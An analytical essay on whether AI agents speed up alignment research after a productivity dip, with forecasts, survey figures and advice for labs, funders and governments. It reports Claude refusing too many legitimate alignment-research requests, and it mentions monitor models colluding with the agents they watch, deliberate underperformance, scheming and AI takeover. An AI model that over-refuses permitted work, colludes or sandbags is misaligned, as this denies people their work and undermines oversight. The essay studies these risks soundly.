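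Argon was the first of those four models, so the two statements partly cover the same work, and a payoff arriving between them probably doesn't explain the difference. More likely, they measure different things. AI can be a major factor in progress without making progress faster than its old trend, and a company can release models more often without improving them more quickly. The incentives also differ. An executive talking to a newspaper has reason to make progress sound fast, while a finding of acceleration would have made the safety report's assessment of risk less reassuring.

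Neither company's public record shows a clear dip. Anthropic's looks most like slow progress that later sped up, and Google DeepMind's looks most like steady growth. If Google DeepMind is at an earlier point on the same curve, its index should start rising faster in 2027. If it doesn't, Anthropic's acceleration was probably due more to its particular models, its compute or the way it measures progress.

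### What staff say about themselves

Staff report much larger gains than either index shows. Brinsa describes informal emoji polls in October in which Anthropic employees put their own speed-up from the company's best internal model at about 12 times, on average. Cotra finds that this fits surprisingly well with her own rough estimate of 10 times. But in the calculation behind the table above, a twelvefold speed-up for staff would make overall progress nearly three times as fast, not twice. Either the payoff from the newest model was still to come or, more probably, staff overestimated their speed-up.

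METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that an internal staff survey was little help in judging the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. One researcher, whose account is more informative than the average, reported that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. This is a real gain, but its size depends on how good the extra ideas are.

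Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers, and tried to measure speed and value separately. For value, it asked in one question how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of the value produced was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the question's wording. On those figures, only 20% to 50% of the extra speed turned into extra value. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project doesn't really need.

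Looking back, respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. These figures rise steadily, but respondents might well remember a gain of 1.3 times even if they had gone through a real dip. METR's randomised trial was under way in March 2025, and the developers in it felt 20% faster while AI was making them slower.

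METR has reasons to distrust the larger answers in particular. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could see public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to respond.

METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They are the surveyed group most like safety staff, since METR evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR suggests that they may know its earlier findings and lower their estimates accordingly, perhaps by too much. They may also do different work, or have fewer opportunities to switch to tasks where AI helps most. If their work explains the smaller gains, alignment teams with similar tasks should expect smaller gains too.

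Neither Anthropic's polls nor METR's survey gives a separate figure for alignment researchers, and no AI company seems to have published one. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety research, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. So outsiders can't tell whether safety teams got a proportionate share of compute as the company's research sped up. A safety team that got less than its share could have better agents but still have to wait for compute to run its experiments.

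### One safety researcher's two estimates

Safety researchers' personal accounts are less systematic, but they show in detail where the time goes. The forum post *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes a project on parameter decomposition, which tries to break a neural network's parameters into parts that people can understand. The team tried more than 20 ways of scoring its method on toy models, tiny networks that take minutes to train. It ran each version with many settings, studied the graphs, guessed what was going wrong and ran more experiments.

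The researcher thought that a fleet of agents could go through several rounds of this alone, then give people a short list of results to review. The researcher also expected that, with no further progress in AI models, 6 to 12 months of work on tools would make the project 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier. The latest month or two had already sped it up by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 2. Of these accounts, this one comes closest to directly forecasting a delayed payoff, because the models stay the same and all the further gain comes from complementary investment.

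Two months later, the researcher cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Training runs took more than three hours instead of less than one, the results were harder to interpret, and people had to think much harder about which version to try. The invented figures below show how this could halve the benefit of the same tools.

| Hours per round of experiments | Toy model | Real model |
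|---|---|---|
| Setting up runs and reading results | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting for training | 1 | 4 |
| Thinking about what to try next | 1 | 3 |
| Total without agents | 8 | 13 |
| Total if agents cut the first row to half an hour | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Speed-up | 3.2 | 1.7 |

Agents save five and a half hours in both cases, but those hours are a smaller share of the work on the real model. A team that moved to the real model would finish fewer experiments, even though its tools worked as well as before. If it tracked its output, it might mistake the drop for the dip of a J-curve. But output would not recover as people gained experience unless agents also got better at choosing what to try or the team bought enough compute to shorten the runs.

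Many alignment projects start with toy models because they take little compute, then move to real ones to test whether the idea works there. In these projects, the gain from agents may be largest at the beginning, the opposite of a delayed payoff. The ten failures that Chen and colleagues gave their agents were closer to the early stage, with half-hour training runs and clear scores.

This is one person's impression of one project, and the researcher admits to having generalised too far from recent work. They still thought they had underestimated the speed-ups overall. In the original post, they expected larger speed-ups for most other safety research, which they considered less conceptual than their own. Another researcher agreed that people waste a huge amount of time on routine work, but doubted that agents could easily take it over and expected better infrastructure to help more.

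### Which alignment tasks agents have taken over

Africa's broader account draws on conversations with several organisations and sorts alignment work by how easily AI can do it. The table summarises what Africa expected in March 2026.

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated in 6 to 12 months |
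| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Agents could handle experimental projects by mid-2027 if recent trends continue, but not a full research cycle |
| Making a vague concern precise | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | About twice as productive, with no larger change for 18 months |
| Deciding what matters | Choosing which research directions to pursue | Probably the last to change |

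The forecast for specified tasks was roughly right by late 2026, at least where someone had set up the work beforehand. Agents were running whole series of training experiments by August. But ARE-bench found that they still struggled in researchers' own untidy workspaces, so a "specified" task has to include a lot of context that researchers usually don't write down.

As Africa describes it, Anthropic in March 2026 sounds like a company in the middle of a productivity lag. Staff tried to have AI do as much of their jobs as possible and told the teams that train the models where it failed. They wrote shared documents for Claude to read and made videos of it at work to help people check what it had done. They thought the main remaining obstacles were Claude's lack of context and tools. Africa concluded that the company could still make easy gains by building more infrastructure.

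Better tools won't remove every obstacle, such as models refusing to help. Africa cites evidence from inside the UK AI Security Institute that Claude refused too many requests related to alignment research. A team that asks an agent to build a deceptive model to test a way of detecting deception might often be refused. The team can reword its requests, but a lasting fix has to come from the company that trains the model.

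Smaller safety organisations were further behind. In March 2026, the alignment research groups LASR and FAR had only early-stage plans to automate their projects. If they needed the 6 to 12 months of work on tools that the parameter decomposition researcher had in mind, they would finish between September 2026 and March 2027. By then, newer models would have replaced the ones they started with, and they would need to rebuild some of the tools.

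## How a lag would distort forecasts

Most forecasts of research progress extrapolate from recent results. For a team on a J-curve, these forecasts will be too low while the team is building its tools and too high just after the tools start to raise its productivity.

### Extending the wrong quarters

The ten researchers who spend two quarters building a harness produce 10, 7.8, 7.8, 18 and 18 units over five quarters, starting with the quarter before they adopt agents. The table shows what three forecasters would predict from different parts of that record.

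| Quarters the forecaster has seen | Method | Forecast for the next quarter | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to third | Straight line from the first to the third | 6.7 | 18 |
| Third and fourth | Same growth rate again | 41.5 | 18 |
| All five | Best-fitting straight line | 20.2 | 18 |

A manager who believed the forecast of 6.7 might cancel the harness just before it became useful. A forecaster who saw only the jump from 7.8 to 18 would expect output to keep more than doubling and would predict 96 units for the sixth quarter. Fitting a line through all five quarters helps, but it still extends a single step as if it were a trend, so the error grows by 2.6 units every quarter.

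An empty gain makes early figures look too good, whereas a dip makes them look too bad. In the first section's example, a team's count rises from 10 studies a quarter to 20 after six months and 30 after a year, while the number of sound studies falls to 8. Extending the count in a straight line gives 50 studies a quarter after two years. Suppose a company wants 240 sound studies before it relies on a new way of overseeing its models. If it assumed all 30 studies a quarter were sound, it would plan for two years of work, but at 8 sound studies a quarter the work would take seven and a half years.

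This mistake also lasts longer. The forecast of 6.7 looks wrong as soon as the next quarter's figures arrive, but a team with an empty gain can keep meeting its forecasts until someone rechecks the studies.

### Forecasts that were too low

Developers in METR's 2025 trial took 19% longer when they could use AI. In METR's follow-up, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI. A forecast of a lasting slowdown based on the first trial would probably have been wrong within a year.

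Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who model when AI will be able to automate coding, used METR's follow-up more carefully. The follow-up implied that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. Daniel Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought the follow-up understated the gain. He also considered Anthropic's staff survey, which gave a figure of 4, and a private estimate of 1.7 for research labour as a whole. His median for coding was 2. That seems a reasonable way to combine the evidence, but the inputs varied so widely that his estimate depended heavily on his judgement.

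The private estimate came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimated a factor of about 2 at Anthropic in October.

Greenblatt had explained his reasoning in April, in the Redwood Research essay on Claude Mythos Preview. His best guess, held with low confidence, was that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees work 1.55 times as fast. He distrusted the survey figure of 4 because Anthropic had published almost nothing about what it asked or how long people spent answering. He also believed well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5. The model wasn't public, so he couldn't check by watching other people use it.

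In that essay's model, making staff 1.55 times as fast speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.18 if compute for experiments doesn't change. That is near the bottom of his range for the year. Staff would have to be about twice as fast to reach the top of the range, 1.3, and about 5.3 times as fast to reach METR's figure of 2. So his forecast was consistent with his evidence, and he said in advance that he would radically shorten his timelines if he learned that the survey's figure of 4 was accurate.

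Greenblatt may not have been wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a true pace of 1.3, the top of his range. And if Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, AI's contribution was closer to what Greenblatt expected.

Forecasters with better access were also slow to recognise the change. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. In November, it dated the start of Anthropic's faster progress to October 2025. The June test could easily have missed an acceleration because it was quick and its tasks were too easy to show Mythos 5's limits. The trend may also have included models that were already part of the acceleration, which would have made fast progress look normal.

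In July, Kwa guessed that AI's effect on research could double the pace of progress "in the next year or so". METR's November figures imply that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.8 within three months of that guess. Cotra made forecasts about software engineering on January 14. About a month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that they already felt "much too conservative". In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

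### What a missed forecast can prove

These forecasts all erred in the direction one would expect if AI companies had been going through a J-curve, but other causes would produce the same error. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists several explanations for the jump in scores at Mythos Preview. Anthropic had been behind on the index and might have caught up. It might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring progress forward in a way it could not keep repeating. Models might also have learned general skills that help on many agentic tasks. Todd's remaining explanation is the only one in which the progress comes from AI making researchers much more productive.

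Outsiders also had old information. Brinsa notes that METR could date a model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, even if the company never released it. Forecasters who have to wait for public releases will notice an acceleration late, whether or not a dip came first.

Evidence for a J-curve would have to show that researchers first shifted time to building tools, and that those tools later raised their output. Teams that had built more tools should also have gained more from the same model. A forecasting error shows none of this. It is even weaker evidence about alignment research, because almost all of these forecasts were about capabilities.

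Forecasters now risk making the opposite error. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as it used to. If it stays at that speed, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old pace. If its speed keeps doubling every year, they will bring 8.7 years' worth. A forecaster who mistook a one-time speedup from better tools for a compounding one would overestimate two years of progress by more than a factor of two.

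The steeper forecast could still be right. AI that improves AI research can keep raising the pace in a way that a finished harness cannot. Unreleased models' scores also make a one-off jump less plausible. Forecasters should probably give weight to both possibilities until there is data on how much of the gain came from tools that companies can build only once.

### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

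The same errors affect companies' safety rules. Suppose the ten researchers' managers plan to hire more reviewers once total output over the past four quarters reaches 1.4 times its old level. Output jumps to 1.8 times the old level when the harness is ready, but the four-quarter total takes nine more months to reach 1.4 times. Six months of that delay come from averaging over four quarters, and the other three come from the low quarters during the dip, which are still in the total.

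Anthropic has a real rule of this kind. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains two ways for the company to meet the threshold for automated research in its safety policy. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of progress, and has three conditions:

- Capabilities advance as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace.
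- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to still greater acceleration.

The baseline has to allow for the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Otherwise, if a company slowed down while reorganising and used that period as its baseline, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. METR's baseline for its estimate of 1.9 included a slow stretch, so that estimate doesn't directly show whether the threshold has been met.

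Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most sceptical option was "unlikely within 3 mo", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five people at first gave a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with them individually. In its original review, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

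METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and the model's public record. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced researchers. For example, agents might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people chose the overall direction. METR recommended tracking leading indicators, such as how quickly algorithms were becoming more efficient and how much the company was spending on research inputs. METR later found that the pace had already picked up by then, although it thinks AI was not yet the main cause.

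By August, Anthropic was using leading indicators, and it reported an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated that the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. METR thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR published its review on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date it was assessing, and a company working at twice its old pace makes more than seven months' worth of progress in that time.

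Anthropic revised its account twice around the time of that review. In the October 26 prospectus for its stock-market listing, it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it stated that it had met the threshold. It based that decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling.

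A rule that includes expectations can trigger a response before the slow evidence arrives. If the managers of the ten researchers had trusted their tests of the half-built harness, they could have started hiring reviewers before output rose. This matters when the response takes time to prepare. Anthropic's plans include recording critical AI development work, using AI to search the records for security threats, and testing models' alignment more systematically.

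The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the company's forecast. Anthropic has not said which models it expects to cause the acceleration, when, or by how much. Its forecasts for future models were among the evidence that METR could not publish in its November assessment. A company could also use optimistic or pessimistic forecasts to choose when a rule applies. Publishing the forecasts after a delay, along with what happened, would let outsiders judge their accuracy without revealing current plans.

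The threshold also covers only how fast capabilities advance. If alignment research fell behind because safety teams were still adjusting to agents, Anthropic would not meet the threshold any sooner, even though the danger would be greater.

### Telling a dip from a bottleneck or an empty gain

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking how AI changes research. Some would help distinguish the three patterns, but the list doesn't include how often findings replicate or how uplift changes with time since adoption, which are two of the most useful measurements for this purpose. The table shows what one would expect to see under each pattern.

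| Measurement | Dip | Lasting bottleneck | Empty gain | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent building tools | High, then falls | Falls, but output stays flat | Often low | No, needs tracking software |
| Studies waiting for review | Backlog grows, then shrinks | Backlog persists | Little backlog, because reviewers approve quickly | For code, but seldom for findings |
| Share of findings that replicate | Roughly steady | Roughly steady | Falls | No |
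| Uplift by time since adoption | Below 1, then rises | Rises, then levels off early | Rises in counts but not in replicated findings | In some studies of programmers |
| Safety and capabilities teams compared | Later adopters catch up | Gap remains | Safety counts rise without more sound results | Headcount exists, uplift mostly doesn't |

Time records would improve a forecast the most. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, with separate categories for setting up tools and for reviewing AI output. In the earlier example, such records would show a forecaster at the end of the third quarter that the ten researchers were spending 40% of their time on the harness. They produced 7.8 units in the other 60%, so they would produce 13 if they spent all their time on research. Even if the harness were useless and still took 10% of their time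 to maintain, they could produce 11.7 units, well above the straight-line forecast of 6.7. To predict the full 18 units, the forecaster would also need to know how much the harness helps, which the team could estimate by trying a few studies on an unfinished version.

The software doesn't exist yet, and some employees would object to it. It would also miss time people spend thinking away from their computers, a serious gap for conceptual research.

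A team could record how many finished studies are waiting for review and how long each one waits. These figures need to be read alongside the results of later checks, because careless approval can clear a backlog just as better tools can. Chan and colleagues propose randomly sampling AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and recording what kind of review each item had, what defects people found and when they found them. If defects become more common while the amount of review stays the same, the work is probably getting worse. They rate this as one of the harder metrics to collect. Researchers may disagree about what counts as a defect in a paper, and some defects appear only long after publication. Existing checks may also be better at catching human errors than AI errors.

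Measuring a replication rate reliably takes a larger sample than most teams have. If a team rechecks 20 findings and 18 hold up, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Researchers would need to recheck about 100 findings from before the team adopted agents and 100 from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 75%. Several organisations would probably have to pool their results, and start soon, while they still have enough findings from before they used agents heavily.

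Measuring uplift by time since adoption is easier, because a company could add one question to its staff surveys about when each person began using agents. It should compare people using the same model in the same month, so that it doesn't mistake a better model for the benefits of experience. Self-reports could still hide a J-curve because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people may overestimate the benefits of a new tool and then, once they are used to it, expect more before they count something as a real boost. Reported uplift could then stay flat while actual uplift rose. Timing a sample of standard tasks would be a useful check on the self-reports.

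Companies already have some of the remaining data. They publish many benchmark and misalignment results, and their personnel records contain headcount and seniority by role. Anthropic tracks merged code per person and has surveyed staff across its research teams. Chan and colleagues think surveys comparing safety teams with other teams are highly feasible, since most organisations can already run them.

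Such a comparison has to account for when each team started. Suppose a capabilities team and an alignment team both follow the path of the ten researchers, but the alignment team starts two quarters later. In its first quarter with a finished harness, the capabilities team produces 18 units while the alignment team produces 7.8. A forecaster who saw only that quarter might conclude that alignment research is much harder to automate, even though both teams would be producing 18 units two quarters later.

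## When to invest if the payoff is delayed

A delay in alignment research does more harm when capabilities research is moving faster, because more powerful models arrive during the delay. Suppose a company's capabilities research runs at twice its old pace while its alignment output falls to 78% of its old level for six months, as it did for the ten researchers building a harness. In those six months, capabilities research makes as much progress as it used to make in 12 months, and alignment research makes as much as it used to make in 4.7, a gap of 7.3 months.

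The dip accounts for only 1.3 months of that gap. The other six months would have opened even if alignment output had stayed level. If alignment research then runs at 1.8 times its old pace, it is still slower than capabilities research, so the gap keeps growing. At 3 times its old pace, it closes the gap in about seven months. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds of capabilities research.

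| Pace of capabilities research | Gap after six months | Time to close it at 1.8 times the old alignment pace | Time to close it at 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.7 months |
| 1.5 | 4.3 months | 14 months | 2.9 months |
| 2 | 7.3 months | Never | 7.3 months |
| 2.5 | 10.3 months | Never | 21 months |

These months are not truly comparable across the two fields, because capabilities researchers can at least point to an index of benchmark scores and alignment researchers have nothing similar. The fields also don't have to stay level, as long as the safety work that a particular model needs is finished before a company relies on it. One model might need far more new work than the next.

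### How late a team can start

In the earlier example, the harness took six months to build and slightly more than six months of use before the team's total research output passed what it would have been with agents alone. A team that has to finish in less than about a year would therefore do better to skip the harness. With nine months left, building it would yield as much research as 10.1 months at the old pace, compared with 11.7 months for agents alone. With 18 months left, building it would yield 26.3 months' worth, compared with 23.4.

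Lermen (2026) collects some AI companies' forecasts of when AI research will be automated. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI research and development will happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. These dates may prove too early, but a safety team could reasonably plan around them. The last sensible time to start a six-month build is late 2027 if the deadline is the end of 2028, and about now if the deadline is the start of 2028.

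### Which field will speed up first

Jan Wehner expects most areas of capabilities research to become ten times as fast before safety research does. Wehner scored five areas from each field on seven factors, including how clear the feedback is, how much the work depends on new insights and how much a shortage of compute slows it. On a ten-point scale of how easily AI could speed them up, the capabilities areas averaged 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. The main exception was research on better pretraining algorithms, a capabilities area that scored below several safety areas because it needs so much compute.

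Nearly all of the difference comes from feedback. If the safety areas had feedback as clear as the capabilities areas have, and nothing else changed, their average would rise to 6.39. The scores come from about a week of work and combine one person's judgement with ratings by AI models, so the decimals mean little. But they suggest that good benchmarks would do more than anything else on the list to help safety research catch up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also warns that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure.

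Wehner could be wrong for two reasons. First, safety research depends less on compute than capabilities research does, and this advantage should grow as AI labour becomes plentiful. But compute would have to matter more than twice as much as Wehner assumed for safety to come out ahead. Second, capabilities researchers may lose some of their quick feedback, because once agents can work on a task for a week, it takes a week to find out whether a new agent does it better.

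### The case for building now

Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In a personal essay, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, he argues that safety researchers should build pipelines that a new model can plug into on the day it is ready. A team with such a pipeline gains from a new model instead of going through another dip in productivity. For example, if a company wants its next model to monitor other agents, the safety team prepares tests before the model is finished. These check whether the model would collude with the agents it watches and whether it deliberately underperforms. If it passes, it can start monitoring almost immediately.

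Hobbhahn also lists preparations that abundant AI labour would hardly speed up. Improving physical security and changing an organisation's habits can each take months or years. A safety team that will need a lot of compute has to persuade the company's leaders to provide it before everyone else wants it too.

He concedes that AI systems as good as top human safety researchers will make almost all of this preparation obsolete. The benefit is a head start, which he hopes will be at least a few months, so that each model can help make the next one safer. Some readers objected that automating only the experimental side of alignment could help start rapid self-improvement before anyone has a theory that holds for far more capable systems. That is a good reason to keep people working on theory, but holding off on the experimental tools would not produce that theory.

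### The case for waiting

Waiting makes sense when better models will soon do the building. Jaffe and Sherburn's improvement to their harness gave only about the same gain as six weeks of progress in models. Waiting can also make sense for whole projects. A researcher facing seven months of heavy engineering might instead spend six months on ten small projects, then have stronger agents complete the large one in two months. The large project would be finished a month later, but the researcher would also have the results of the ten small ones.

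A formal model gives a rough test of when waiting pays. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that divides its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research during a period of rapid AI progress. Safety knowledge accumulates and reduces the danger from every later model, so knowledge gained early protects against more of the total risk. Early compute is also cheaper to take from customers, because the models it runs are less useful to them. The company should therefore do relatively more safety work at the start, unless the productivity of safety research is rising faster than

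G/2 − r = (ln 2)/12 − 0.03/12 ≈ 5.5% a month

Here compute doubles every six months, G is its growth rate, and r is a discount rate of 3% a year. Growth of 5.5% a month means nearly doubling every year, and Gan's full condition is even stricter.

Jaffe and Sherburn found growth rates on both sides of this threshold. The best models' efficiency at choosing experiments has grown by about 23% a month, which would favour waiting, but the quality of their final results has grown by only about 4.6% a month, too slowly to favour it. So the case for waiting may depend on whether alignment needs many adequate experiments or a few excellent ones.

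Gan's formula also assumes that productivity rises as models improve, whatever the team does. Fast growth of that kind is a reason to wait. In the harness example, however, output rises from 78% to 180% of its old level in six months, equivalent to 14% a month, only because the researchers spent those months building. When fast growth depends on a team's own preparation, it is a reason to prepare sooner.

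Bad timing could do a lot of harm. At full speed, Gan's scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project. If the company takes a constant share of compute from customers for extra safety work, the risk falls to 58%. If it does more of that work early, with the same total loss to customers, the risk falls to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, the early schedule lowers it to about 14%. These figures follow from the scenario's assumptions, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

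### Plans that leave most of the work until late

In an interview with Rob Wiblin in October 2025, Cotra discussed the major AI companies' shared plan to use AI to make AI safe once it can do most of the research. People have often used a new technology against the problems it created, as when police used cars to chase criminals who fled in them. Early systems that can automate research could help people control and align the next generation, which could then do the same for the one after. By then, AI labour might be so abundant that months of human effort today would look trivial.

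Cotra is fairly optimistic about this approach, but she thinks uncontrollable superintelligence could arrive a year or less after AI automates AI research. No company has committed to moving a particular share of its AI labour to safety when that period begins. According to the full transcript from 80,000 Hours, people will slow the work down if they check everything the AI systems produce, but if they don't, they may hand those systems the power to take over.

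A lag would use up much of such a short window. Suppose agents could make alignment research ten times as fast. A team that had prepared would do 120 months' worth of work in a year, while a team that spent the first six months in a productivity dip would do about 65. Greenblatt similarly guesses that integration delays and other difficulties might waste half the benefit in a quite optimistic scenario where AI makes research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another.

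A team that plans to rely on late AI labour therefore has a reason to prepare for it. When research runs ten times as fast, 18 days will produce as much as six months does today, so a six-month project now is worth doing if it saves more than 18 days later. But experiments on today's models may be a poor guide to later ones, and a team that trusts the results too much could miss a fatal problem. The tools and practice gained from this work are safer to carry forward than the exact findings.

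Human understanding may be worth even more. On the multiplicative view in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, what people learn now is worth ten times as much research later. A respondent suggests working until then on problems that must be solved before AI can safely speed up research, problems that AI will hardly speed up (such as policy), and problems that a few years of human effort could turn into something AI can work on.

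### Investments that outlast a model

The disagreement over whether to build now or wait is partly about what to build. The table gives a rough judgement of how long different investments last.

| Investment | Likely useful life | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | One model | The next model needs different instructions, or fewer |
| Harness code tied to one model | One model, with some parts lasting longer | The weakness it made up for disappears |
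| Benchmarks | Several models, with upkeep | Models score almost perfectly or recognise the test |
| Datasets and records of experiments, including failures | Years | Researchers stop studying that kind of system |
| Replication standards | Years | Agents learn to meet them without doing sound work |
| Trained reviewers | Years | Agents judge research better than people do |
| Access to compute | As long as the agreement lasts | Managers give the machines to another team |

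Some short-lived tools are still worth building because they take little time to make. Agents tend to make larger mistakes with specialised interpretability software than with popular programming libraries, since less of it appeared in their training data. A short guide covering those mistakes might take a week to write, and would help safety research much more than capabilities research.

Test environments for small models could stay useful longer than expected. In *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety*, Greenblatt mostly accepts that safety research on later models will be worth more, but gives two reasons why models like today's may still matter. Companies might be unable to build much stronger models that they are confident aren't scheming, so the models they trust to monitor others could resemble current ones. Automated researchers may also be short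 of compute, and so run most of their experiments on small models.

Greenblatt illustrates the second reason with an experiment that requires running a large model a million times, while planning it requires only 1,000 runs. Spending 10,000 runs on planning would be worthwhile if it produced an equally informative version for a model that needs a hundredth of the compute. The total compute would fall from about a million runs to the equivalent of 20,000. A team that builds good small-scale tests now might therefore still be using them when agents do most of the research.

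### When a dip would hurt most

The safety tax is the extra money, time or lost performance involved in building AI safely. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models competitors who split their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them beat their rivals. A dip in alignment productivity raises this tax. At 78% of the old output, the same safety work takes 28% more researcher time, while at 180% it takes 44% less. A company racing a close rival would need the extra researcher time for safety just when it was least willing to spare it.

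The tax is probably highest when AI is somewhat more capable than people. Weaker systems can do less damage, and by the time much stronger ones arrive, researchers may have learned how to align them. Between those stages, AI could have automated capabilities research but still be poor at the judgement that alignment requires. Companies would then need a lot of safety work and have the least AI help relative to that need.

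*Slowing AI* gives another reason why time could be especially valuable near the end. Researchers may by then have the dangerous model and be able to work on it directly. Losing a month to setting up tools would do far more harm then than it does today. In Gan's scenario, which lasts 18 months at full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

Alignment teams should therefore try to go through their productivity dip early. They can't avoid later dips entirely, but they can keep them small. As the most dangerous period approaches, a team should become more reluctant to replace tools that work, even if the replacement would pay off within a year.

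### What a laboratory should build first

A company that expects a lag should start with hidden benchmarks and review procedures, because agents can't improve results that nobody can score. It should start training reviewers at the same time. It can then build the harness, keeping the parts that depend on one model easy to remove. It could also give its safety team each new model a month before the capabilities teams get it, so that the safety team does some of its adjusting before capabilities research speeds up.

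The company should settle the safety team's share of compute before compute is in short supply. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Gan cites a figure from Anthropic that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026.

Gan also considers where extra compute should come from, comparing how much risk each source removes relative to the services customers lose. In the baseline, taking compute from capabilities research removes more risk for the same loss of services if that research uses more than 64% of the company's compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which points towards slowing capabilities research. But that figure includes free users and internal use,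 so the share used for research could be below 64%.

The company should change its plan if the team is still spending as much time on tools after two quarters as it did at the start, or if new models keep making the harness useless within six months. In either case, the team would do better to use agents without building custom tools around them. If the tools work and findings replicate but alignment still progresses more slowly than capabilities, further reorganising is unlikely to help. The company would then have to move compute to safety or slow its capabilities research.

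### What a funder should pay for

Africa advises funders to stop paying for people whose main job is to carry out specified experiments, since AI agents will soon do that. Africa would instead fund research infrastructure and senior researchers with good judgement, though with low confidence about hiring many of them. A funder could also pay for shared benchmarks, because otherwise each group's productivity will dip while it builds its own.

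Hobbhahn suggests funding in stages. A new organisation would get $2.5 million to automate one safety method, with $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments and $400,000 for a final series of runs. Each run would cost twice as much as the one before, up to $200,000. If the method reliably improved with more spending on compute, the funder would pay for larger runs. If not, the organisation would close or try again.

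A lag makes the timing of such reviews important. A funder who counts findings after six months will tend to close the groups that are still building and keep the ones that skipped that work. A fairer first milestone would be a benchmark that outsiders can use, with replicated findings due about a year later. Africa would also rethink the plan if somebody found a fast way to check alignment claims, or if better general reasoning suddenly gave agents good research judgement. In either case, more of the money should go to compute and less to people.

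### What a government should do before a slowdown

A slowdown in capabilities research helps much more if alignment teams have already built their tools. If they start building on the first day, a six-month slowdown yields 4.7 months' worth of alignment research at the old pace. If their tools are ready, it yields 10.8 months' worth. For a 12-month slowdown, the figures are 15.5 and 21.6 months. A government considering a short pause should first fund or require this preparation. If the pause also stops the release of new models, harnesses will stay useful for longer.

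The slowdown has to be long enough for safety research to reduce the danger sufficiently. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) imagines a government that promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, but also to delay AI development by no more than 12 months so that a rival can't overtake. Without any safety knowledge, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If a company devotes all its compute to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17. The company has 30 months, including 18 of normal development and 12 of delay.

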